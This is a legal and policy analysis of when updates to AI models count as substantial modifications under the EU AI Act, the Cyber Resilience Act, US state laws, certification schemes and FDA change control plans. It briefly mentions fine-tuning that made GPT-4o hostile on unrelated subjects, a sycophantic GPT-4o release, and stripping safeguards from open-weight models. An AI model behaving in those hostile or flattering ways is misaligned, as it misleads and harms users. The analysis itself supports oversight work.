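Lawyers disagree on whether the modified model is legally a new model. Technology's Legal Edge describes it as a separate model, while Clifford Chance thinks the Commission deliberately avoided saying so. The label makes little difference to the modifier, who owes the same duties either way.

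Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. So if M's developer and one of its customers each trained M further with 40% of the original compute, on the same data and with identical results, only the customer would become the provider of a new model. The rule looks arbitrary as a test for changed models, but it makes more sense as a way to decide who must do the paperwork, since the developer was already responsible for M and the customer wasn't.

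The guidelines don't make clear who has to document a change below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible even for modifications it did not make, except perhaps where the modifier sells the result under its own name. The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, so Orrick advises providers to use their contracts to demand reports, audit rights and compensation for fines. This is difficult for developers of open-weight models. They may lose the exemptions for free and open-source models if they attach too many conditions to their licences, and they have no contact with most of the people who download the weights.

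### Whether small changes add up

Suppose a customer modifies M ten times, each time with 5% of the original compute, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

| After change number | Total added | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 5% |
| 3 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 15% |
| 6 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| 7 | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 35% |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 50% |

The customer never becomes a provider if each change counts separately, but if the changes are added together, it becomes one with the seventh change, or with the third if it can't find out M's original compute and must use the fallback. The guidelines don't specify which method is right. Orrick recommends keeping a running total, because the Commission stresses responsibility over a model's whole life and adds up all the training compute when it decides whether a model has systemic risk.

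Orrick's advice to add up the changes is prudent, and there is another reason to do so. If each change counted separately, a company could avoid the rule by stopping a long training run every few days and calling each part a separate modification, which no sensible regulator would accept.

But adding up the compute from every update has a drawback for continually updated models, because the total can only rise. Suppose a company builds on someone else's model and updates it every five hours, using a ten-thousandth of the original compute each time. It would pass a third of the original compute after 3,334 updates, or just under two years, even if the later updates mostly reversed the earlier ones and the model behaved much as it had at the start. Cursor is in this position with Composer, which it built by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If Cursor has already used more than a third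 of the compute used to train Kimi, it is presumably a provider, and later updates are changes to its own model. If it hasn't, it could become a provider through an update no different from the one before.

Adding up the compute is even harder when several companies modify a model in turn. If ten firms each add 5% of the original training compute and pass the result on, none of them uses close to a third, but the last one sells a model with 50% more training compute than the original. The tenth firm might even compare its work with the model it received, which already contains 145% of the original compute, and get 3.4% instead of 5%.

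High-risk systems raise a similar problem, because each update in a series can be too small to affect compliance on its own. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office could require a periodic check on whether the small updates add up to a substantial modification. This would catch gradual changes without interrupting everyday development, although CERRE acknowledges that it would add to companies' compliance work. It also seems fairer than a running total of compute, because changes that cancelled each other out would not count.

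### Counting compute or testing behaviour

The main advantage of a compute test is that a company can apply it before training starts. The company knows roughly how much training it has planned, so it can easily calculate whether it will become a provider. Two companies with the same plans and the same information about the original model get the same answer, and a regulator can check that answer against invoices for computer time. A behavioural test can be run only after the company has paid for the training, and it requires a choice of questions and a threshold that nobody has yet set.

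However, changes that take little compute can matter a great deal. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o hostile on unrelated subjects by training it on only 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, so 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations for a model with a trillion weights, all of them in use. That is less than 1/500,000 of the threshold for M. Editing a system prompt or removing a filter takes no training. The test can also count a model as new when little about it has changed, since a company could use 40% of the original compute to teach a model the company's document formats and change little else.

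When the Commission adopted a similar threshold to decide which models are general-purpose, it called training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and it may use benchmarks in future. Formally, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's capabilities or risk, and compute is only an indicator of such a change. Someone who stripped the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model could therefore become a provider while staying far below the one-third compute threshold. However, the Commission's own summary gives the impression that only the compute figure counts, and most companies will probably read it that way.

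A compute test is acceptable for deciding who must write the documentation, where a mistake means some missing or unnecessary paperwork, but it is a poor way to decide whether a model is still safe. A regulator could combine the two methods by requiring a short, standard set of behavioural tests after every modification and imposing the full duties only on modifications that fail those tests or exceed the compute threshold. The cost of testing would fall mainly on small firms, which the Commission's high threshold was meant to protect.

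### The Cyber Resilience Act and the login feature

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has almost the same definition of substantial modification as the AI Act, but limited to cybersecurity. A change counts if it affects compliance with the essential security requirements or modifies the intended purpose. The European Commission has published far more detail on how to apply the CRA's definition than the AI Act's. The examples below come from its *CRA draft guidance* of March 2026.

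| Update | Substantial? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A "remember me" option stores login tokens on the user's device | Yes | Someone could steal the tokens, a risk the maker had not assessed |
| A patch stops attackers from getting round the login | No | It removes a risk and adds none |
| A messaging app adds group chats | No | The maker had already assessed them |
| A dashboard that displayed data from machines can now control them | Yes | The product has a new purpose |
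| A security update moves file encryption from the user's device to the maker's servers | Yes | The product no longer does what the maker had assessed |

The size of the update doesn't matter. The maker has to consider whether the update opens a new route for attackers, makes a new kind of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known one. Star's *EU Cyber Resilience Act new implementation guidance* still uses the login feature to explain the final version of July 2026. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, quotes a passage from that version under which a harmless security update isn't substantial "even where that update may introduce significant technical changes". Addleshaw Goddard, another firm, reports that the Commission also clarified that a security update can be substantial if, for example, the maker had not foreseen that it would redirect the product's data or add a connection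 that outsiders can reach.

Under a recital in the Act (European Union, 2024), a new feature is treated the same whether it arrives separately or together with a security update.

A substantially modified product counts as newly placed on the market, but the new assessment should concentrate on the modified parts. The period during which the maker must fix security faults doesn't automatically restart, though the maker has to reconsider its length. According to Orrick, if the product was on sale before the Act's main duties begin in December 2027, a later modification doesn't oblige anyone to bring the whole product up to the new standard.

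CERRE recommends the method of this guidance to the AI Office, and the analogy with AI partly holds. Memory resembles the login feature because it is a small convenience that also stores personal information and gives attackers a new place to hide instructions. The analogy is weaker for patches. A programmer who fixes a login fault can usually see which lines of code have changed and what depends on them, but training a model to resist a new trick changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and narrow training can affect its behaviour on unrelated subjects. The presumption that a safety fix only reduces risk should therefore be weaker for AI models, and developers should have to test for side effects before relying on it.

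### California, New York and Colorado

American state laws use similar phrases but explain them much less. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase. A developer could reasonably argue that it means a change in dangerous abilities, since the law is about catastrophic risk, but a critic could just as reasonably argue that new weights are enough.

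SB 53 is clearer about compute. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Small changes therefore add up in California, at least towards that threshold. Model M, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, is not a frontier model there, but would become one if its developer trained it further with a little over 7 × 10²⁵ operations. A customer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations.

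SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so a model that never leaves the company has not been deployed. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. This deals with previews more clearly than anything in the EU's AI Act, though people can still disagree about a tester's main purpose.

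The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "deploy" more broadly. It included a developer's own use of a model, except as reasonably necessary for developing or evaluating it. A company that used an unreleased model for its accounting would have deployed it. Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

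Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offers a narrower alternative to the EU's test, because it concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It defines an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. A change of any size can count, but not an improvement that creates no new risk. The words "deliberate" and "foreseeable" would probably also exclude the slow drift of a continually trained model, where nobody chose the result and each step looked harmless. Legislators postponed the Act in 2025, before its main duties applied, to give themselves time to reconsider it, so companies may never have to apply this definition.

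### Model M's changes under each test

The preview of 10 January and the launch of 1 March are first releases, not modifications, so only the definitions of supply and deployment matter for them. In the table, the recruiting tool is a vendor's high-risk product that calls M's alias, and the vendor has not planned for any changes to M. The Cyber Resilience Act would not normally cover M, and SB 53 would apply only if training M had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The columns for these two laws show what would happen if they applied.

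| Event | New general-purpose model in the EU? | Substantial modification of the recruiting tool? | Substantial under the Cyber Resilience Act? | New report under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April: edited system prompt | No | No, if the tool has its own prompt | Only if it adds a security risk | Probably not |
| 20 June: new weights behind the alias | No, because the developer made the change | Yes, if accuracy or bias has shifted enough to affect compliance | Only if it adds a security risk | Depends on the meaning of "substantially" |
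| 1 September: customer's fine-tune | No, because 0.1% is far below a third | No, because the tool doesn't use this variant | Yes, because the purpose is new | No, because the customer is not a frontier developer |
| 20 December: newly trained replacement | Yes, if it comes from a new pre-training run | Probably | Probably | Yes |

The customer's fine-tune of 1 September is the smallest training change in the table but has the clearest effect on people's lives. The compute test doesn't cover it. The AI Act's rule on changed purposes does, because the customer turned a general model into a recruiting tool, although the customer benefits from the later start of the high-risk rules. Colorado's 2024 definition would probably also cover it, because training a model to rank applicants is deliberate and carries an obvious risk of discrimination.

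The new weights of 20 June are the most awkward case, because the recruiting vendor may now be selling a substantially modified product without knowing it, even though M's developer has made no new model and owes the vendor no new conformity assessment.

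## Certificates and approvals for systems that keep changing

The vendor of that recruiting tool may also have a certificate, and after 20 June its customers could reasonably ask whether it still applies. The answer depends on what the certificate covers. Some certificates cover one exact version of a product. Others cover a product for a fixed time, or cover mainly a company's procedures. The US medical device regulator has a more ambitious method and can approve a product together with the changes its maker plans to make.

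### One exact version

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A laboratory examines one version, and a certifier issues a certificate for that version. Since even a small patch creates a version that nobody has certified, the certifiers needed a procedure for updates. The one in CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), a document from the board that develops the standard, works like this:

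1. The developer lists the differences between the new version and the certified one.
2. For each difference, the developer works out which evidence from the original evaluation it affects, such as the design documents, the user instructions, the tests or the analysis of weak points. It then updates the evidence and tests the product.
3. The developer sends its findings to the certifier in an impact analysis report.
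4. The certifier decides whether the changes are minor or major. If they are minor, it adds the new version to the existing certificate and publishes a short report. If they are major, an independent laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing any earlier results that still hold, and the certifier issues a new certificate.

A newer edition of these requirements appeared in February 2024. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certifier CSEC, follows that edition and still offers both routes.

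The certifier classifies a change as minor or major by its effect on the evidence, so a change that touches most of the product can be minor and a change to a tiny part can be major. The CCDB warns that a bug fix could be either. New hardware underneath the product is usually a minor change if it is outside the certified part and connects to it in the same way as the old hardware. A change to the list of security functions is major.

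The standard has several levels of thoroughness. At the lowest, a developer can change the source code without affecting the evidence, because the evidence doesn't include the code. A superficial certificate therefore stays valid through more changes than a thorough one. If a company advertises that its certificate has remained valid through many updates, the reason may be that the evaluation was superficial.

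Common Criteria also addresses small changes that add up, which the EU's compute threshold for modified models does not settle. A set of minor changes counts as major if their combined effect on security is major. In *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*, Japan's certifier, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), tells developers to compare each new version with the one originally certified as well as with the previous one. Adding a version does not extend the certificate, which keeps its original end date, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*.

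A product can also become less secure without changing, because attackers learn new methods. A developer can ask for a reassessment, in which the laboratory tries current attacks on the unchanged product. In Japan, the developer must choose before applying whether the certifier will publish the report, and it can't later switch from secrecy to publication.

| Result of the reassessment | Developer chose publication | Developer chose secrecy |
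|---|---|---|
| The product still resists attacks as claimed | The certificate runs for longer, by default five years from the reassessment | Nothing changes |
| It no longer does | The certificate stays valid, but the certifier publishes the lower level of resistance | The certificate is no longer valid |

A developer that fails can't keep its certificate while keeping the secret. A similar rule could be useful for AI models, because a snapshot becomes easier to misuse when someone publishes a new way around its safeguards, even if its weights never change.

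The rest of the procedure would be hard to apply to a model because the second step requires the developer to trace the effects of each change, which is rarely possible after further training. A careful certifier would have to treat almost every weight update as major and, at Cursor's pace, would receive nearly five impact analysis reports a day.

### A fixed period

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, avoids this difficulty by setting a time limit on audits. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

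The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 30 / 40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a poor result if it publishes the figure.

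If new weights arrive three months after the audit and the tool then selects only 24 of every 100 women, the ratio falls to 0.60, but the employer's website can still show 0.75 for another nine months. The law requires an audit of "such tool" but has no test for deciding whether the changed tool is a different one that needs its own audit. Employers must also publish a "distribution date", which the city's rules define as the day the employer began using the tool, so it doesn't identify the version.

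The audit can be out of date even on the day it is published, because auditors normally work with records of the tool's past decisions, and an earlier version may have made some of them.

Under Article 44 of the EU's AI Act, a certificate from a notified body (an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products) can last up to five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and up to four years for the other high-risk uses the Act lists. A system that changed every five hours would go through about 7,000 versions in four years. The notified body can renew the certificate after a reassessment, or suspend or withdraw it early if the system no longer meets the requirements.

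These periods are maximums. While a certificate is valid, Annex VII of the Act requires the provider to tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new conformity assessment.

Providers of recruiting tools, like those of most systems on the high-risk list, normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without supervision by a notified body. They have no certificate from a notified body, so Article 44 sets no date by which someone has to review the tool again. A vendor whose tool never undergoes a substantial modification could rely on its first assessment indefinitely, although it must keep monitoring how the tool performs.

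### An organisation's procedures

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. The organisation has to assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor its systems and correct problems. An outside auditor reads the organisation's documents and checks whether staff follow them. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit every year.

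The standard requires an organisation to repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when it proposes a significant change. But the organisation decides which changes are significant, and the standard doesn't require any particular level of accuracy or fairness from a model. A company could replace a model's weights repeatedly and keep its certificate, provided it followed its own procedures each time.

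This kind of certificate suits a continually updated service, and an auditor might notice gaps, such as nobody testing edits to the system prompt. But a company can follow good procedures and still release a bad update. OpenAI tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before launching it, and a certified company could have run the same tests under its written procedure and released the same model.

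AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, requires tests of the product as well as a check of procedures. At launch, the certificate lasted a year and required new technical tests at least every three months, a much shorter interval than under the New York law or Article 44. The tests show how the agent behaves at the time, but some products change many times before the next test. Cursor could ship more than 400 versions of Composer in three months.

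### A product and its planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the same problem with medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change generally requires a new application, so software that improves with every batch of patient data would need one application after another.

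Since 2023 the FDA has authorized some AI devices together with a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests they must pass. If a listed change passes its tests, the manufacturer can make it without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives detailed advice on writing these plans. The current version, from August 2025, keeps the same three-part structure for plans. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

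**The description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, supporting another make of scanner, or improving results for a group of patients who were scarce in the original data. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

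**The modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

- *Data management* covers where new data will come from and how the manufacturer will keep test data away from the people training the model.
- *Retraining* covers which parts of the model may change and what prompts the manufacturer to retrain it, such as a certain amount of new data or a noticeable drift in the patients' data.
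- *Performance evaluation* covers the measurements, the statistical tests and the pass marks, all fixed in advance. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it must record the failure and leave the device as it is.
- *Update procedures* cover how the manufacturer will install the change, tell users about it, revise the instructions and watch for problems afterwards.

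**The impact assessment** connects the other two parts. For each change, the manufacturer compares the altered device with the original, lists the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests deal with those risks. The manufacturer must also consider how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them. Changes that are harmless separately could be harmful together, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

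The plan is binding once the FDA has authorized it. A manufacturer that departs from it is generally selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, and the FDA can seize the device or ask a court to stop its sale. Changing the plan itself normally requires a new application.

Users of these devices also get more information than users of most chatbots. The instructions should explain that the device has a plan and may change, and describe the version now in use. If a device must carry a unique identifier on its label, each new version needs a new identifier. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have needed a new identifier for each of the several versions of GPT-4o that users received within five days.

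### Changes inside and outside a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is software for intensive care. It reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original device's.

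The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is two percentage points. The retrained version gives significantly fewer false alarms and detects 89.5% of emergencies in the test. That looks safely above 88%, but the result is an estimate from a limited number of cases. The manufacturer also has to work out how far off it might be:

| Emergencies in the test | Measured sensitivity | Lower end of the 95% range | Result |
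|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 89.5% | 88.2% | Pass |
| 500 | 89.5% | 86.8% | Fail |

If sensitivity is measured on 2,000 emergencies, the manufacturer can install the update, revise the instructions and tell users. If it is measured on only 500, the manufacturer has to keep the old version or collect more data, even though the measured sensitivity is the same.

The margin is measured against the original device. If each version only had to come within two points of the one before, ten updates could lower the sensitivity from 90% to 70% without any version failing its test. The FDA recommends testing against both the original and the latest version. Similarly, a new device that seeks clearance by comparison with an older one must be compared with the older device as it was before any changes under its plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a new application.

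In a second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the same software and finds that it can now predict that a patient will become unstable. The sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are unchanged. The manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan covers only detection and contains no method for testing predictions. This is so even though the manufacturer used the planned retraining method and the software improved.

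A planned change can also fall outside the plan because of how the manufacturer carries it out. In another of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings planned to improve it for patients with a particular condition. It did so, but had to use a different standard from the one in the protocol to decide which answers were correct. The FDA would require a new application for this too. Otherwise, a manufacturer could choose its standard after seeing the data and make almost any update pass.

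*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes a real update to Fibresolve, software for diagnosing a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. The protocol also required a check that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

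*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Dabek and colleagues, who did the count, found that 72% of the plans contained all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. They called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity but could not identify the cause. One plausible reason is that a manufacturer has to know years ahead what it will want to change, and must design the tests before it has the data.

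Most of the plans are probably for occasional updates that people approve, not for continual learning. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them. But in late 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorized any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive.

### The AI Act's exception for planned changes

Similarly, under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, if a high-risk system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance are not a substantial modification if they were "predetermined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appear in the technical documentation. The general definition of substantial modification also excludes planned changes, so an ordinary update that the provider planned should not count as one either.

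*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. A vendor might write only "we will retrain the model every month on recent applications", or also list the data sources, the pass marks for each group of applicants and the steps to take after a failure. Only the longer version resembles an FDA plan. CERRE reads the exception as covering only changes within the limits set in the original risk assessment, which would require a vendor to set some limits.

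A second and probably more important difference is that the FDA reviews every plan before authorizing the device, while a European recruiting vendor assesses its own tool, so it writes its own plan and decides whether that plan is good enough. CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice. A vendor that assesses its tool for many possible changes does more work at the start and has less to repeat later. But a vendor could describe future changes so loosely that no change would fall outside the plan, and an authority might not discover this until someone complained.

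### Whether anyone can plan what a model will learn

Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that nobody can yet guarantee in advance how further training will change a language model or other deep-learning system. A provider can predetermine the training method and the type of data, but not the resulting behaviour. If Article 43(4) requires a provider to predict that behaviour, hardly any modern system could qualify for the exception, even though legislators wrote it for systems that continue to learn.

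The best reply is that a plan can set limits on test results without predicting what retraining will do. The manufacturer of the intensive-care software doesn't know how retraining will change the weights, but it will test each version and discard any with a sensitivity significantly below the limit before it reaches a patient. The wording of Article 43(4) allows this reading, since it mentions changes to a system's "performance" as well as to the system. A provider could predetermine a range of performance and keep every version inside it.

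This reply works well for a device with one job, because doctors agree on what the alarm should detect and a few measurements cover most of what can go wrong. A general-purpose model can fail in ways that nobody has thought to measure, and limits on test results don't protect users from those failures. For example, the GPT-4o models trained on insecure code might have met the requirements of a plan that tested only refusals.

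Frequent updates also cause a statistical problem. Suppose a manufacturer sets its pass mark so that a version right at the limit of acceptability has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If it trains 20 such versions and tests each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A company updating every five hours would make 20 attempts in just over four days. Developers who reuse the same test data can also gradually learn what it contains. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this, but a plan for hundreds of updates would need either a much stricter pass mark or a steady supply of new test cases.

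A plan could still work for the recruiting tool, which has a narrower job than the model inside it. The plan could allow the vendor to replace the model with a newer snapshot if accuracy and the impact ratios stay within stated limits on a fixed set of applications. Nothing in the AI Act clearly rules this out. The FDA might be more reluctant. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that an authorized plan does not give blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement", autonomous learning or new uses. A replacement that must pass fixed tests isn't unrestricted, but swapping the whole model is a much bigger change than retraining an alarm on more of the same data.

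### When a planned update upsets other systems

Even a good plan normally covers only one product. In CERRE's hospital case, a planned update makes surgical risk estimates more accurate but can disrupt other vendors' systems that use them. The ward monitor, for example, has sensitive alarm settings for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, to avoid giving nurses too many alarms. Another system uses the monitor's output to help allocate intensive-care beds.

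It may seem odd that better information could make the monitor worse. Suppose the hospital treats 1,000 patients, and the update correctly moves 100 of them from the high-risk group to the low-risk group:

| | Patients before | Complications before | Patients after | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 700 | 14 (2.0%) | 800 | 22 (2.75%) |
| High risk | 300 | 58 (19.3%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |

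The 100 patients who moved from the high-risk group to the low-risk group have an 8% risk of complications. That is below the high-risk group's average and above the low-risk group's, so the move raises the average risk in both groups although no patient has become sicker. The monitor's vendor tested the looser settings on a group in which 2% of patients had complications. The settings now apply to a group with a rate more than a third higher, and the monitor may miss some of the extra cases. Its certificate is still valid because nobody has changed the monitor.

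The FDA's guidance partly addresses this. It includes a question for manufacturers about whether they need to test a changed device together with other equipment that uses its output. But a manufacturer may not know which other products a hospital has connected, and the hospital may lack the skill to test them. As a practical minimum, the provider of the risk estimator could tell the hospital before the update how many patients will change groups. The hospital could then ask the monitor's vendor to check the alarm settings, or run the old and new estimates side by side for a few weeks.

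CERRE leaves open who should be responsible in such a case. The provider of the estimator seems best placed to give the warning, because only it knows that the update is coming. The hospital is the only party that can see the whole chain, so it should probably decide when the update goes live. This works only if the customer can postpone updates, which an alias doesn't allow.

### Which certificates survive Model M's June update

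Suppose each kind of certificate was issued on 1 March 2026 for M, its developer or a product that uses M. On 20 June the developer moves the alias to new weights without telling anyone. This doesn't affect certificates for the launch snapshot, which still expire on their normal end dates. The table shows what happens to the others.

| Certificate | Still valid for the alias after 20 June? |
|---|---|
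| Exact version, by the Common Criteria method | No, until a certifier accepts the new weights, probably after a new evaluation |
| New York bias audit of a hiring tool that uses M | Apparently yes, until 1 March 2027 |
| Notified body's certificate under Article 44 for a high-risk product that uses M | Only if the change doesn't amount to a substantial modification |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate held by M's developer | Yes, if the developer followed its own procedures |
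| AIUC-1 certificate for an agent that uses M | Yes, but the agent needs new tests by about 1 September |
| FDA authorization with a change control plan for a device that uses M | Only if the plan covered the change and the new weights passed the tests before patients were exposed to them |

The certificates that most easily stay valid after an update give the least information about the new weights. The ISO certificate remains valid because it never covered M's behaviour. The bias audit did assess that behaviour, at least indirectly, but its figures could be wrong for more than eight months. By the time the audit expires, the 20 December replacement will have changed the model again. The quarterly tests are a reasonable compromise for an ordinary business tool, since they would leave the new weights unexamined for only about ten weeks.

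An FDA-style plan gives the most protection, but it can't work if the device calls M's alias. The manufacturer has to test a change before using it, and on 20 June M's developer changes the weights behind the alias before the manufacturer has tested them. Even if the new weights would have passed every test, the manufacturer has departed from its plan, possibly without knowing. To follow the plan, it would have to call the snapshot, test the newer weights when the developer offers them under a fixed name, and finish before the developer retires the old snapshot.

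## Warranties on a service that its supplier can change

If a device manufacturer departed from its approved plan because M's developer moved an alias, the developer may owe it something, depending largely on the warranties, which are the seller's promises about the qualities of what it sells. Some warranties are in the contract, and the law adds others.

A warranty on goods normally describes their condition at delivery, because the seller doesn't control them after that. If a kettle fails after 18 months, the question is whether it was already faulty at delivery or the buyer damaged it later. This reasoning doesn't work for an online model, because its developer controls it until the moment it answers and can make it worse long after the customer has signed up.

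### Conformity throughout the contract

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (the Digital Content Directive) has separate rules for digital services that a supplier provides over time. It has applied since January 2022 and protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. It also covers free services if the supplier uses the consumer's personal data for more than running the service and obeying the law. That probably includes most free chatbots, since their developers often train models on conversations. The Directive excludes healthcare and financial services.

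A product "conforms" if it is what the consumer should have received. The date on which it has to conform depends on how the supplier provides it:

| | Supplied once, such as a downloaded program | Supplied continuously, such as a chatbot subscription |
|---|---|---|
| When it must conform | At the time of supply | Throughout the contract |
| How long the supplier must provide updates | As long as the consumer may reasonably expect | Throughout the contract |
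| Faults for which the supplier has the burden of proof | Those that appear within a year | Those that appear during the contract |

The last row matters a lot for AI, because a chatbot user has almost no evidence of which version gave an answer. The Directive requires the developer, which has the logs, to show that the service conformed. The consumer presumably still has to point to something that went wrong, and must cooperate if the cause might be their own device or connection.

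A service has to match its description in the contract, but this rarely helps chatbot users. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood in November 2025. None clearly described the service's features or gave any assurance of its performance or stability.

The Directive's second standard is more useful. It requires the service to be fit for the normal purposes of such services and to have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, taking the supplier's public statements into account. If M's developer advertised M as good at reading handwriting, that claim counts toward the standard unless the developer corrected it before the consumer signed up or can show that it couldn't have affected the consumer's decision.

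The service must also match any trial version that the supplier offered before the contract. Suppose someone tries M's free version on 15 June and pays for a subscription on 25 June. The weights changed on 20 June, and if the new model is noticeably worse than the one they tried, they have a good argument that the service doesn't conform.

The supplier must provide the updates needed to keep the service in conformity, including security updates, and tell consumers about them. This duty can require a developer to change a model that users are happy with. For example, if someone publishes a way to extract private data through M, M may no longer be as secure as consumers can expect. The developer then has to repair it, even if the repair makes M worse at some other task. The duty doesn't require a developer to offer a better model each year.

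If the service doesn't conform, the consumer can ask the supplier to fix it free of charge within a reasonable time. The supplier can refuse if this is impossible or disproportionately expensive, as restoring old weights for one subscriber might well be. The consumer can then ask for a price reduction or end the contract, though a paying consumer can't end it if the supplier proves that the fault is minor.

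These remedies are often worth very little to an individual. In January 2026 OpenAI mistakenly shortened ChatGPT's Extended thinking time for 25 days. If this made a €20 monthly subscription worth a quarter less, the price reduction would be about €4. Hardly anyone would pursue that alone, so enforcement probably depends on consumer organisations and public authorities. Each member state must give at least some of these bodies the power to act.

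### When a supplier may change the service

Article 19 of the Directive deals with changes that go beyond keeping the service in conformity. A supplier may make one if:

1. the contract allows it and gives a valid reason;
2. the consumer pays nothing extra;
3. the supplier informs the consumer clearly; and
4. where the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the supplier describes it reasonably in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email, and explains the right to leave.

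The consumer then has 30 days to end the contract free of charge, counted from when they receive the information or when the supplier makes the change, whichever is later. After a silent update the consumer has received no information, so the 30 days have arguably not begun. The consumer loses this right if the supplier lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still conforms. A developer could therefore avoid such cancellations by offering snapshots in its consumer app.

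OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* follow part of this scheme. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes that "materially adversely impact" the user. Its examples of reasons for changing the service include security, new legal requirements and "changes we make in the usual course of developing our Services". The last of these could cover almost any change, so if it counts as a valid reason, the first condition excludes very little.

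The terms also provide for less notice than Article 19 requires. The third condition requires notice of every change beyond those needed for conformity, including improvements, while OpenAI promises notice only of harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues found that all six services reserved the right to change without notice. A supplier can't use its terms to remove a consumer's rights under the Directive, and OpenAI acknowledges that consumers keep their statutory rights. But a user who reads only the terms may conclude that the sole remedy for an unwelcome update is to stop using the service.

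### American law and the moment of delivery

Nearly every American state has adopted the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law. These rules recognise two kinds of warranty. A seller gives an *express warranty* by making a factual claim or promise about the goods, by describing them or by showing a sample, if this forms part of the basis of the deal. *Implied warranties* arise without any promise. A merchant's goods must be fit for their ordinary purposes. If a seller knows that the buyer is relying on its expertise to choose goods for a particular purpose, the goods must be fit for that purpose too. A seller can exclude the implied warranties by selling goods "as is".

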